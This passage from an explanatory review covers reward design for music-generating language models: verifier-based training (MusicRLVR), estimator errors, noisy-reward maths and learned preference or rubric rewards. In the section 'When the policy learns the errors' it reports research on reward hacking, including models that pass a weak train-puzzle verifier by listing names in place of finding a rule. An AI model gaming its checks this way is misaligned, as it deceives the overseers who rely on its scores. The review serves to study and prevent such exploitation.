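With average credit alone, training also reinforces the four near misses. The bonus almost eliminates that reinforcement and strengthens reinforcement of the complete success. In a group with no complete success, the bonus has practically no effect, because every reward is 0.7 times the average credit and normalisation removes the common factor.

Grading can't break every tie. On a prompt with a single rule other than form, the graded reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the same as the binary reward. Of the 6,000 training prompts, 2,046 contain one rule. Ties also return as the model improves and whole groups begin to pass. Over all 300 updates, 72% of groups had no variation in reward under the binary reward and 66% had none under the graded one.

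### Training a model with MusicRLVR

Liu and Tang started from Qwen3-4B. They generated 6,000 prompts with one to three rules each and raised the share that asked for a form from 21% to 33%. Each update used six prompts, with eight rollouts for each, so 300 updates used 14,400 tunes. Training updated all the model's parameters and took about 3.7 hours on three accelerators. The reward needed no human ratings, example tunes or learned reward model.

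Liu and Tang compared this run with several alternatives. One model learned by imitation from 12,890 pairs of instructions and tunes, which they built from a collection of traditional Irish music. Another began with the same imitation training and then trained with the graded reward. For a third, they used the verifier as a filter. The untrained model wrote 14,400 tunes, they kept one correct tune for each prompt that had any, and the model trained on the resulting 773 examples.

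The table reports all-satisfied rates.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Mixed suite | One rule | Four rules | Form | All 2,180 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.160 | 0.225 | 0.037 | 0.100 | 0.068 |
| Imitation of its own correct tunes | 0.543 | 0.960 | 0.163 | 0.758 | 0.342 |
| Imitation of Irish tunes | 0.477 | 0.745 | 0.231 | 0.600 | 0.346 |
| Irish tunes, then graded reward | 0.577 | 0.880 | 0.350 | 0.383 | 0.424 |
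| Binary reward | 0.797 | 0.960 | 0.469 | 0.908 | 0.545 |
| Graded reward | 0.807 | 0.985 | 0.575 | 0.967 | 0.580 |

Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning with the verifier's binary reward, which alone took the model from 6.8% to 54.5%. The best untrained model in the benchmark reached 21.5%. Grading the reward added another 3.5 percentage points overall and about ten on four-rule prompts, where there are the most near misses for partial credit to distinguish.

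The model improved most on the rules that required counting. Its success on metre rose from 10.9% to 82.0%, on the number of bars from 1.6% to 65.7%, and on form from 5.7% to 65.8%. Of the 58 tunes in the mixed suite that still broke a rule, 48 broke only one.

Imitating Irish tunes first made the final model worse overall. It controlled length better than the model that went straight to reinforcement learning (84.4% against 65.7%) but was much worse at ending on the requested note (48.7% against 79.6%). The KL penalty also kept it close to the imitation-trained model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the starting point from that of the penalty's reference model.

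Liu and Tang report two scores for the graded model on the mixed suite, 0.797 in the abstract and 0.807 in the results table. The success counts support 0.807, since the graded model solved 242 of the 300 items. The binary model solved 239, which gives the abstract's figure of 0.797.

Their appendix on evaluation nondeterminism shows how noisy a single test can be, though it doesn't explain the discrepancy because it concerns a different model, one first trained on Irish tunes. They tested that model twice with the same weights and settings, always choosing the most probable next token. Its score on the mixed suite moved from 0.663 to 0.703, and the verdict changed on 52 of the 300 items. A gap of three items between the binary and graded models on this suite is therefore not evidence by itself that one is better.

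### Which parts of the reward mattered

Liu and Tang then changed one part of the graded set-up at a time and trained a new model for each change.

| Variant | Four rules | Form | All 2,180 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full graded reward | 0.575 | 0.967 | 0.580 |
| Partial credit for readable outputs that the gate rejects | 0.469 | 0.867 | 0.534 |
| All-satisfied term only (binary) | 0.469 | 0.908 | 0.545 |
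| Equal weights for average credit and bonus | 0.406 | 0.883 | 0.502 |
| No bonus | 0.494 | 0.908 | 0.553 |
| Pass-or-fail credit for form | 0.481 | 0.900 | 0.546 |
| Graded credit for both repetition and contrast | 0.394 | 0.942 | 0.515 |
| Equal weights for repetition and contrast | 0.475 | 0.942 | 0.544 |
| 21% form prompts instead of 33% | 0.381 | 0.967 | 0.518 |

Every change lowered the overall rate, from 0.580 to between 0.502 and 0.553. Liu and Tang conclude that every component helps, and their paired tests suggest that the choice of test items is unlikely to explain any of the overall differences. But they trained each variant only once, so the tests don't account for variation between training runs.

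That variation can be large. Liu and Tang used the graded reward to train the model that had learned from Irish tunes twice, with different random seeds but otherwise the same main settings. One run satisfied 80.8% of the form suite and the other 38.3%. Over the whole benchmark, the runs scored about 47% and 42%, a gap wider than five of the eight differences in the ablation table. Runs that skip the imitation stage may vary less, but showing this would require repeated runs.

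The results for different bonus weights are another reason for caution. The overall rate is 0.545 with the bonus alone, 0.502 with equal weights, 0.580 with a 70:30 split in favour of average credit, and 0.553 with average credit alone. It is hard to explain why an even mixture does worse than either extreme while a nearby mixture does best, but variation between runs could produce that pattern. Such variation could also have favoured the full version, and the eight losses are not independent evidence because every variant is compared with the same single run of that version.

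The results for the gate also don't fully match its rationale. When readable outputs that failed the gate could earn partial credit, the trained model did not learn to write fragments, and 2,179 of its 2,180 outputs passed the gate. But it satisfied fewer of the requested rules. Removing the bonus did cause some visible breakdowns. Twenty-five outputs failed the gate, and 19 of them were strings of repeated notes without bar lines that ran to the length limit.

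### Combinations, values and wording outside the training set

Every prompt in the one-rule and form suites, and 201 of the 300 in the mixed suite, also appears in the training data that Liu and Tang prepared, so high scores on these prompts could reflect training on those exact prompts. Liu and Tang therefore kept four pairs of rule families out of training: key with rhythm, metre with leap, last note with form, and length with range.

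On prompts with two or three rules, the graded model met every rule on 81.5% of items whose families had appeared together in training and 59.5% of items that contained an excluded pair. The best untrained model met every rule on 19.5% of the items with an excluded pair.

Four-rule prompts show a similar drop. Training prompts had at most three rules, and the model solved 57.5% of the four-rule prompts without an excluded pair but only 36.2% of those with one. The two suites also differ somewhat in how often each family appears, but that alone probably doesn't explain the drop, since Llama-3.1-70B scored 5.6% and 4.0% on the same suites. The model could combine individual rules in new ways, but it combined them more reliably when it had trained on the pairing.

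Compliance continued to fall as Liu and Tang added rules. With an excluded pair in every prompt, the rate was 23.0% for five rules, 16.0% for six and 8.7% for seven. The untrained model solved one of those 900 items.

New values were harder than new combinations. The model met every rule on 28.7% of items with a metre it had not trained on, such as 5/4, and on 18.1% of items with a new length, such as 24 bars. The untrained model solved no items of either kind.

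The trained model had also come to depend on the wording of its prompts. On 400 items that it solved 90.0% of the time, rephrasing the same rules reduced the rate to 77.7%. Liu and Tang trained another model on three versions of the wording. Rephrasing barely changed its rate (81.5% to 79.7%), but it scored 74.0% on the mixed suite, compared with 80.7% for the model trained on one wording.

The same method worked on the larger Qwen3-8B, whose overall rate rose from 6.4% to 53.0%. Neither model improved at following checkable instructions in ordinary text. On IFBench, Qwen3-4B went from 32.0% to 29.3% and Qwen3-8B from 25.7% to 25.3%, changes small enough to be due to chance.

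## How reliable the checks are

A verifier can pass an output that breaks the rule or fail one that obeys it. Sometimes the measurement is wrong, as when a beat tracker misreads a clip's tempo, and sometimes the code tests something other than what its designer meant, such as the key written at the top of a tune instead of the key of its notes. Training can make both faults worse, because the policy earns reward for any output that passes and may learn to produce outputs that pass despite breaking the rule.

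### Estimating tempo

The beat tracker in librosa, a Python library for audio analysis, first plots the strength of onsets, the moments when a drum hit or note begins, over the length of the clip. It then compares this curve with delayed copies of itself. If the curve matches a copy delayed by half a second, the music probably has a pulse at 120 BPM, and the tracker places beats on strong onsets about half a second apart. Beat This, which Wang and colleagues used, is a neural network trained on music with annotated beats.

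A pattern that repeats every half second also repeats every second, so the curve lines up with itself at 60 BPM as well as at 120. If there are notes between the beats, it may also line up at 240. A tracker makes an octave error when it picks the wrong one and estimates half or double the tempo a listener would tap. By default, librosa weights its estimates toward tempos near 120 BPM, which makes doubling more likely for slow music. At 70 BPM, notes halfway between the beats create a pulse at 140, which is closer to 120 than 70 is on the logarithmic scale librosa uses.

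VIBE's tempo reward accepts half and double tempo. To evaluate the trained model, Bhosale and colleagues measured tempo with librosa and applied two tests. The exact test requires an estimate within 10% of the request, and the octave-equivalent test also allows half or double the estimate. They published five example clips:

| Request | Measured tempo | Exact tempo test | Octave-equivalent test | Measured key |
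|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chillwave, 120 BPM, D major | 119.7 | Pass | Pass | D major |
| Ambient-electronic, 136.4 BPM, A major | 144.2 | Pass | Pass | A major |
| Trance, 125 BPM, F major | 125.0 | Pass | Pass | E major |
| Ambient-electronic, 150 BPM, B major | 133.9 | Fail | Fail | B major |
| Slow ambient, 69.8 BPM, G minor | 133.9 | Fail | Pass | A major |

The measurement can't show which test is right about the last clip. If the music is slow and librosa doubled its tempo, the exact test fails a good clip. If the music really runs at 134 BPM, the octave-equivalent test, like the reward, accepts a clip that doesn't match the word "slow". A person could check the tempo by tapping along.

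VIBE also did better than Video-Robin on the exact test and had a smaller average tempo error, so its advantage doesn't come only from clips at half or double the requested tempo.

Rounding is another, smaller source of error. Every measured tempo in the table equals 5,625 divided by a whole number, which matches librosa's default settings for audio at VIBE's sample rate of 48 kHz. With these settings, librosa can report 133.9 or 137.2 BPM but nothing in between. The clip that should have played at 150 BPM needed at least 135 to pass, so it would have failed if librosa had rounded a true tempo of 135.2 down to 133.9.

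### Estimating key

Bhosale and colleagues measure key by adding up the energy in each of the twelve pitch classes and comparing the result with a template for each of the 24 major and minor keys. Each template has a 1 for every note in the scale and a 0 for every other note. The closest template gives the key.

These templates can't distinguish relative keys, the major and minor keys that share the same seven notes. F major and D minor, for example, have identical templates, so every clip matches both equally well. The program has to break the tie by something other than the music, such as the order in which it tries the keys. The exact key test requires the right mode as well as the right home note, so if the program tries major keys first and keeps the first of two tied results, no clip can pass the test for a minor key. All five measured keys in the table are major, including the one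 for the G minor request. This is only weak evidence that the program breaks ties this way, because the other four requests were for major keys.

Bhosale and colleagues also report a looser key test that accepts the relative key, so a tie between a key and its relative no longer matters. But this test also accepts the parallel key, such as G major for G minor, which shares only four of the seven notes.

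Weighted profiles can separate relative keys because they give more weight to the key's home note and other prominent notes. A tune that keeps returning to F fits F major better than D minor, though the difference can be small. Liu and Tang ran a profile analysis on 400 traditional Irish tunes in written notation, which gives the software every note exactly. The analysis matched the key written on the tune only 75% of the time. When they also accepted the relative key, agreement rose to 89%, so relative keys account for 56 of the 100 disagreements. They suggest that very short tunes, many notes from outside the key, and modal tunes (whose scales are neither ordinary major nor ordinary minor) could explain the rest.

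### The key check in MusicRLVR

The key of an ABC tune is written in a header line, so a verifier could read that line. On the Irish tunes this check would be right every time, because the header is also the reference answer. But a model in training writes its own header, and it could write "G major" above music in C major. Checking only the notes prevents this but would reject a quarter of the real tunes.

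Liu and Tang therefore require the header to match the request and the analysis of the notes to give the requested key or its relative. This combined check accepts 89% of the Irish tunes, so if their written keys are correct, it wrongly rejects about one real tune in nine. It can also wrongly accept a tune in the relative key.

To see how much the second error mattered, Liu and Tang rescored saved outputs without the allowance for relative keys. Among the untrained models, Qwen3-32B had the largest drop, six percentage points on one suite. A MusicRLVR model first trained on Irish tunes lost at most three points on any suite. The allowance therefore explains little of that model's improvement, but Liu and Tang did not rescore the model with the best overall score.

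The other verifiers work directly on written notes and need no estimate. Liu and Tang tested all eight on 32 tunes built to have known properties, and every verdict was correct. They then took one tune that met six rules and changed one property at a time. Each change reversed only the verdict it should have. They also report that the metre check agreed with the declared time signature on all 400 Irish tunes, but this shows only that the software reads the signature correctly. The harder part of the check is adding up the notes in every bar, and only four of the 32 constructed tunes tested metre.

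### A gap that training did not exploit

These tests covered the rules but missed a fault in the gate, the initial check that rejects malformed tunes. The prompt specifies a single voice, but most of the gate's checks applied only to the first part of the score, so a tune with a second voice could pass. Some tunes with lyrics, grace notes or missing headers could also pass.

Liu and Tang later wrote a stricter gate and applied it to 43,920 saved outputs. It rejected 201 that had counted as successes. These included every success from ChatMusician, the specialised music model, mainly because its tunes lacked a required header. The gate rejected no successes from the three main models trained with reinforcement learning, across 6,540 outputs.

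The faulty gate was part of the reward throughout training, but these models did not come to rely on it. One likely reason is that they rarely or never wrote a second voice during training, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the rollouts.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes looking for such faults before training by fuzzing the verifier, which means feeding it many unusual inputs and looking for wrong verdicts. The paper applies this to verifiers for computer code and for structured commands to software tools. For example, a verifier that runs only the tests visible to the model may reward a program that fails on every other input. For an ABC verifier, useful test cases would include second voices, lyrics and headers that don't match the notes.

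### What random errors do to a reward

Even a check that is usually right can produce mostly wrong rewards when few outputs comply. Let $z$ be 1 if an output obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and let $v$ be the verifier's verdict, with 1 for a pass. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of compliant outputs that pass. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-compliant outputs that pass. The average verdict is then

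$$E[v \mid z] = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,z$$

A compliant output ($z = 1$) receives an average reward equal to the true positive rate (TPR), and a non-compliant one ($z = 0$) receives the false positive rate (FPR). With a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05, the average rewards are 0.95 and 0.05, compared with 1 and 0 for perfect checks. If the errors are random, training still favours compliance on average, but the signal is weaker.

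Individual rewards are less trustworthy. Llama-3.1-70B satisfied four-rule prompts 4.4% of the time. At that rate, 440 of 10,000 outputs would comply, and 418 of those would pass the check. So would 478 of the 9,560 outputs that break a rule. Only 418 of the 896 rewarded outputs, about 47%, would therefore comply.

The table repeats the calculation for other rates of compliance, keeping the TPR at 0.95.

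| True compliance | Measured pass rate, FPR 0.05 | Rewarded outputs that comply, FPR 0.05 | Rewarded outputs that comply, FPR 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 9.0% | 47% | 81% |
| 20% | 23.0% | 83% | 96% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 95% | 99% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 99% | >99% |

False positives do the most damage early in training and on hard prompts, where few outputs comply. When 4.4% of outputs comply, cutting the false positive rate from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the share of rewards that go to compliant outputs from 47% to 81%. Raising the true positive rate to 1 instead would increase that share only to 48%.

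The same formula can correct a reported pass rate. If $m$ is the measured rate and $p$ is the true rate of compliance, then

$$p = \frac{m - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

In Wang's study of newer music generators, the key detector S-KEY found the requested key in 66.7% of ACE-Step 1.5's clips. If S-KEY is right 80% of the time, about as often as it agreed with expert listeners, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other 23 keys, its true positive rate is 0.80 and its false positive rate is about 0.009. About 83% of the clips would then actually be in the requested key. This correction is rough because key detectors tend to confuse related keys more than distant ones.

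In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of correcting GRPO for the verifier's two error rates. Both improved reasoning performance, whether the errors were artificial or came from real verifiers, and one was more stable when errors were frequent. The team also used an appeals process to estimate during training how often the verifier rejected correct answers.

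### When the policy learns the errors

The calculation above assumes that every non-compliant output has the same chance of passing. An FPR of 5% could instead mean that one kind of non-compliant output makes up 5% of the total and passes every time. Outputs of that kind would earn 1, while a compliant output would earn 0.95 on average. Training could then make them more common, and an error rate measured before training would no longer apply.

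Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts in recent work. In one, training tolerates wrong passes at error rates of up to 20%, and any exploitation comes from habits the model already had. In the other, training amplifies exploitation that starts from a few examples, and systematic verifier errors can slow learning, stop it or make it collapse. The difference between random and systematic errors may explain part of the disagreement.

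Some of the clearest evidence of amplification comes from Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. They gave language models puzzles about eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that explained the direction, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A simple verifier checks whether the answer assigns every train in the puzzle the right direction. A model can pass it by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule. A stricter verifier renames the trains and cars before applying the same answer, so a list of the old names fails while a real rule still works.

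Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with a simple verifier and one with a strict verifier, and kept everything else the same. When they trained on the simple verifier, the model's scores on both verifiers rose together until about halfway through training. The simple score then kept rising while the strict score levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. When they trained on the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero. They ran each version only once, on one type of puzzle, but the gap that opened in the first model is hard to explain as random error.

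Helff and colleagues also tested existing models on 1,000 puzzles each. GPT-5 mini used the shortcut on 83 of them at its highest reasoning effort and on none at its lowest, while the larger GPT-5 used it on four. The models that they believe had no training on verifiable rewards never used it. This comparison is weaker evidence than the training experiment, because OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-5, so they had to presume that it used verifiable rewards, and because two OLMo 3 models that did train on such rewards never used the shortcut.

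Across all the models, more than 90% of the shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles. GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, produced most of the shortcuts. When a model rarely finds a real solution, a shortcut may be its only way to earn reward. The same could happen with prompts that combine many musical rules.

A policy can also satisfy a correctly coded rule and still fail the user. For example, an answer can meet every format requirement without addressing the question. Yoon and colleagues study this problem.

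### Testing with a different estimator

If the same estimator provides both the reward and the test score, you can't tell from the score whether the policy has learned the estimator's mistakes. A common remedy is to train on one estimator and test on another. The music studies only partly do this.

Wang and colleagues used Beat This for both the tempo reward and the tempo score, and S-KEY for both the key reward and the key score. The gains in both scores could therefore come from clips that follow the request more closely or from clips that suit these particular tools. The team ran a small listening test because automatic evaluators "can be gamed", but it covered a model trained for general quality, not the tempo and key models.

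Bhosale and colleagues used different methods to reward key and to test it. The reward combined a key detector with a weighted profile, while the test used the simple templates of ones and zeros. But both rely on the energy in the twelve pitch classes, so a clip that distorts those measurements could cause errors in both. For tempo, they tested with librosa but didn't specify a tracker in their definition of the reward, so it is unclear whether the test was independent of the reward.

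Liu and Tang deliberately used the same verifiers for training and for the benchmark. Sharing them is less of a problem for written notes, since two correct programs should count the same number of bars. The key check and the gate are the weak points, and the stricter versions of both provided a partly independent test.

A second estimator helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two beat trackers may both double the tempo of a slow clip, so their agreement doesn't show that the tempo is right. Another check, similar to the renaming test for train puzzles, is to alter a clip in a known way and see whether the estimate changes to match. Raising every note by two semitones should raise the detected key by the same amount, and playing the clip 10% faster should raise the estimated tempo by 10%. This would expose unstable estimates but miss many octave errors, because a tracker that doubles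 the original tempo will often double the new one too.

Listeners can check for errors that the estimators share. If they heard 100 clips that passed the verifier and found that 95 complied with the rule, the estimated compliance rate of 95% would have a standard error of about two percentage points. The clips need to come from the trained policy, since the untrained one may not yet produce the outputs that mislead the verifier.

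## What a learned reward can and cannot judge

A clip can match the requested tempo and key and still be dull. A learned reward is meant to detect this, but its accuracy is harder to define than a verifier's, because people often disagree about which clip is better.

### MusicRL and 300,000 listener choices

In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) were the first to train a music generator on human choices at scale. They put MusicLM, Google's text-to-music model, on a public website. Users typed a prompt, received two 20-second clips and could give one a trophy. The site didn't tell them what to listen for. The team kept 300,000 choices, all from users who had played both clips.

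They then trained a reward model that takes a prompt and a clip and returns a single score. On 15,000 choices held back from training, the model gave the user's chosen clip the higher score 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This low figure partly reflects disagreement between people. When the team judged 156 of the pairs, they also matched the users' choices 60% of the time. For text summaries, Stiennon and colleagues estimated agreement at 73–77%.

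A reward model can predict a person's choice better than another person can. Let $q$ be the share of listeners who choose the more popular clip in a pair. Two random listeners agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is 0.60 when $q$ is about 0.72. If listeners split this way on every pair, a model that always picked the more popular clip would match about 72% of individual choices. If some pairs divide listeners more than others but average agreement is still 60%, the highest possible accuracy is between 60% and 72%.

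The users' choices had little to do with the prompt. When Cideron and colleagues retrained the reward model without the prompt, its accuracy barely changed. Users chose the clip that a separate model rated as the better match to the prompt only 51.6% of the time. Audio quality mattered slightly more, since they chose the clip with the higher predicted quality 53.3% of the time. When the reward model received only three to five seconds of each clip, its accuracy fell to 56%, so some of what people liked took longer than that to hear.

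The team trained three versions of MusicLM and asked experienced listeners to compare them on 101 prompts. The win rates leave out ties.

| Reward in training | Preferred to the original MusicLM |
|---|---|
| Match to prompt and audio quality | 83% |
| User choices | 74% |
| Match and quality, then user choices | 87% |

A reward model with 60% accuracy was therefore good enough to improve the generator. If many of its errors are random, they mostly cancel out over thousands of rollouts. Listeners also preferred the third version to the first 66% of the time, so the user choices added information that the rewards for prompt match and audio quality lacked. But all these rewards came from learned models, and none checked a stated rule.

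### CMI-RM and TuneJury

Newer reward models need far fewer human choices because they build on audio networks that other researchers have already trained. *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces CMI-RM, which has about 30 million parameters of its own. It takes a clip and any combination of a text description, lyrics and a reference recording. It returns one score for musicality and another for how well the clip follows the instructions.

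CMI-RM first trained on 110,000 pairs labelled by Qwen3-Omni, a general model that accepts audio, and then on 6,647 examples labelled by people. Without the first stage, its average accuracy on the team's own test fell from 76.1% to 72.2%. Training on the human labels reduced its agreement with Qwen3-Omni about musicality from 80.6% of test pairs to 63.7%.

*TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) learns only from human judgements, with 17,554 training pairs from four public datasets. It takes a prompt and a clip and returns a single preference score. It has about 2.8 million trainable parameters and matched the human choice on 70.9% of 2,035 held-out pairs.

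Both teams used the same two tests. Music Arena is a website where people compare clips generated from their own prompts, and the test uses 1,340 of their votes. CMI-Pref contains 500 pairs of clips judged by annotators whom Ma and colleagues recruited. The table shows how often each model picked the same clip as the human judge.

| Model | Music Arena | CMI-Pref (musicality) |
|---|---|---|
| CMI-RM | 73.4% | 78.2% |
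| TuneJury | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| SongEval-RM | 73.9% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 59.6% | 60.4% |

The best of these models predict a person's choice about as well as another person does. When three annotators judged the CMI-Pref pairs again, they agreed with the original musicality labels 75.2% of the time. CMI-RM scored higher, but it had trained on other pairs from the same collection. For Music Arena, two of TuneJury's developers judged 30 pairs, and their choices matched the votes on 19 and 21 of them. They agreed with each other on 26, which suggests that colleagues may share tastes that the public doesn't.

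Ma and colleagues gave the Gemini and Qwen models no extra training for this task. The newest, Gemini 3 Pro, dates from 2025, so the table doesn't show how well the strongest general models of late 2026 would do.

TuneJury is also less reliable when two scores are close. When the scores differed by at most 0.13, it picked the human choice only 46% of the time, which is close to chance. When they differed by at least 2.64, it did so 97% of the time, although many of those pairs combined songs that musicians had rated very differently. In reinforcement learning, the rollouts in a group share a prompt and a generator, so their scores may be close together. Because group normalisation magnifies small differences, a group of clips with nearly equal scores can produce a strong training signal that is mostly noise.

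### What the scores leave out

SongEval-RM was trained on musicians' ratings of songs and scores only the audio, without the prompt, yet it does as well as CMI-RM on Music Arena. TuneJury receives the prompt but hardly uses it. Adding the prompt changed its choice on 169 of the 2,035 held-out pairs, and the new choice was right on 89 and wrong on 80. In another test, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with people's ratings of musicality but only 0.25 with their ratings of how well the clip matched the text.

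This is partly because one of TuneJury's four training datasets has no prompts, and the annotators for another never saw the prompts. CMI-RM's separate score for following instructions does better. For text-only prompts, its choice of the better match was the same as the annotators' 67.6% of the time.

A learned score can also depend on how the music is recorded. *SMART* (Jonason, Casini and Sturm, 2025) trained a piano generator using only the enjoyment score from Audiobox-Aesthetics, a model that predicts people's ratings of audio. The generator writes notes, and software plays them with recorded piano samples. The same ten pieces averaged 5.35 for enjoyment with one set of samples and 6.60 with another. This difference didn't distort training, because every rollout used the same set. In a test with 14 listeners, training raised enjoyment by about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale.

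Audiobox-Aesthetics often scored the trained model's clips higher than recordings by professional pianists, which Jonason and colleagues treat as a flaw in the score. It also processes only ten seconds at a time, so it can't judge how a longer piece develops.

TuneJury became less accurate on newer generators. Its Music Arena training data end in January 2026, and it matched about 54% of the site's votes from February and March and 64% of those from April. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the drop in accuracy to noisier votes. With about 100 new votes, they fitted a constant correction for each generator and recovered about five percentage points. This correction helps compare different generators, but it can't improve group-normalised training, because all the rollouts in a group come from the same policy and normalisation removes the constant they share.

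*Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (Herremans and Roy, 2026) lists the reliability of preference models among the field's main research challenges. An imperfect score can still be useful in training. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026) describes a 120-million-parameter generator that was trained on the tenth of its own clips that TuneJury scored highest, and was also changed in several other ways. Its average TuneJury score rose from −0.39 to +0.53, and a separate measure of how well clips matched their prompts rose from 0.23 to 0.29. The second result is better evidence of improvement because TuneJury did not produce it.

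### Rubrics and single metrics

Wang and colleagues used general audio-language models as judges, without collecting preferences or training a reward model. The judge receives a clip, its prompt and a rubric, and scores the clip from 0 to 10 on seven qualities. The rubric describes what scores of 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 mean. The reward is a weighted average, with 25% for matching the prompt, 15% each for style and instruments, structure, and production, and 10% each for melody, rhythm, and overall musicality.

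They tried three judges: Music Flamingo, which specialises in music, and the general models Qwen2-Audio and Qwen3-Omni. They don't report how often the rubric scores agreed with listeners. Ma and colleagues' figure of about 60% for Qwen3-Omni comes from a different prompt, so it is only a rough guide.

Their first experiment compared rubric scores with three automatic metrics. CLAP measures how well a clip matches its caption, SongEval predicts musicians' ratings, and Audiobox-Aesthetics predicts ratings of audio quality and enjoyment. For each caption, the generator MusicGen-small made six clips. The team ranked them by one metric or by one judge's rubric score, then paired each of the top two with each of the bottom two. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better clip in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

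The table shows the approximate change in each metric after training, as a percentage of the untrained model's score.

| Ranking used for training | CLAP | SongEval | Audiobox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | +5.6% | +2.3% | −2.9% |
| SongEval | +2.3% | +8.7% | −5.3% |
| Audiobox | −8.1% | −2.4% | +9.0% |
| Rubric, Music Flamingo | +2.4% | +0.5% | +0.5% |
| Rubric, Qwen2-Audio | +2.2% | +1.0% | +0.5% |
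| Rubric, Qwen3-Omni | +0.6% | +0.1% | +0.5% |

Training on any single metric raised that metric and lowered at least one other, while every rubric run raised all three. Wang and colleagues conclude that a rubric gives a broader training signal. But the rubric gains are tiny, and the rubric runs may have avoided trade-offs partly because they changed the model less. A fairer test would compare models that differ from the original by the same amount, for example at equal KL divergence.

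The pattern was also weaker on a second generator, ACE-Step v1. DPO barely changed any of its scores, and only the Qwen3-Omni rubric improved all three metrics.

### How much depends on the judge

With DiffusionNFT, the same rubric had much larger effects on ACE-Step v1, some of them harmful. Wang and colleagues asked each judge either for all seven scores at once (joint prompting) or for one score per conversation (separate prompting).

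| Judge | Prompting | CLAP | SongEval | Audiobox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music Flamingo | Joint | −18% | −11% | −15% |
| Music Flamingo | Separate | +6% | +3% | +3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Joint | −26% | +61% | +14% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Separate | −34% | +31% | +8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | Joint | +4% | +1% | +7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | Separate | +8% | +5% | +5% |

When prompted to score all seven qualities at once, Music Flamingo gave a clip the same score on every quality more than 98% of the time, so the rubric worked as a single vague rating. During training, Music Flamingo's own scores rose on every quality while all three outside metrics fell. When it was prompted for one score at a time, all three outside metrics rose.

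Training on Qwen2-Audio's rewards produced clips with much higher predicted quality but a much weaker match to their captions. The rubric gave prompt match the largest weight, but this had no effect if the judge's score for prompt match didn't track the prompt. Qwen3-Omni was the only judge whose rewards improved all three metrics with both kinds of prompting.

### Judging tempo, key and instruments by rubric

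Wang and colleagues then tested whether a rubric could replace direct measurement. For each of three attributes, they trained ACE-Step v1 once with a Qwen3-Omni rubric and once with the measured reward, using the same optimiser and prompts. The tempo reward gave full marks within 5 BPM, and the key reward required an exact match.

For instruments, a neural network estimated how strongly five instruments were present: guitar, piano, synthesiser, bass and drums. With $p_j$ as the estimate for instrument $j$ and $I$ as the requested set, the reward was

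$$r_{\text{inst}} = \sigma\left(8\left[\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j \in I} p_j - \max_{j \notin I} p_j\right]\right)$$

The reward equals 0.5 when the requested instruments are, on average, as prominent as the strongest of the others. The policy can raise it by making the requested instruments clearer or by removing the others.

The table reports the measured score in both conditions, at its best checkpoint and at the end of training.

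| Attribute | Reward in training | Before | Best | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo | Measurement | 0.268 | 0.555 | 0.500 |
| Tempo | Rubric | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.353 |
| Key | Measurement | 4.3% | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| Key | Rubric | 4.5% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| Instruments | Measurement | 0.414 | 0.592 | 0.538 |
| Instruments | Rubric | 0.414 | 0.443 | 0.402 |

At their best, the rubrics achieved about a quarter of the measured reward's gain for tempo and a sixth for instruments. For key, the best rubric checkpoint got only about three more clips right out of 1,024, which could easily be chance.

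The comparison favours the measured reward in several ways. The test used the same detectors as that reward. The tempo rubric gave only 60% of its weight to hitting the requested tempo and the rest to a steady beat and a suitable feel. It also gave partial credit for half or double the requested tempo, which the test did not. The rubric's tempo score was still rising when training stopped, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

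The failure on key was predictable, because Qwen3-Omni's ratings hadn't separated clips in the requested key from clips in other keys when the team tested the judges on 150 clips with known attributes before training. The team writes in the appendix that they did not train configurations that failed this screening, but they trained this one. The result shows that Qwen3-Omni couldn't supply a useful reward for key, though a judge that recognises keys better might.

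### The listening test and the proposed division of labour

Wang and colleagues also asked seven listeners to compare the untrained ACE-Step v1 with the version trained on Qwen3-Omni's separately prompted rubric scores. In 52 judgements on clips from 40 captions, the listeners chose the trained model 36 times (69%).

The listening test does not clearly support the team's conclusion that listeners can hear the improvement. Their sign test gives $p = 0.008$, but it treats all 52 judgements as independent, although each listener made several. Their 95% interval, which allows for differences between listeners and captions, runs from 48% to 89% and so includes an even split. The listening test also had no clips from a model trained on a single metric, so it can't show whether people prefer the results of rubric training.

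Based on these experiments, Wang and colleagues propose that developers measure attributes such as tempo directly and use rubrics for broader qualities that are hard to measure. The case for measurement is stronger than the case for rubrics, because the measured reward did better on all three attributes with the same generator and optimiser. However, each measurement came from a neural network built for one task. The experiment therefore compares specialised detectors with one general model, and a better general model could change the result.

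Each run in the study used either a measurement or a rubric as its reward, never their sum, and the conclusion leaves combining them to future work. So the study can't show whether a generator would keep its gains in tempo while a rubric improved its musicality, or whether training on one reward would reverse the gains from the other.

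## Ways to combine the two rewards

Training on both rewards at once usually requires merging them into one number. Different ways of merging them can rank the same outputs differently.

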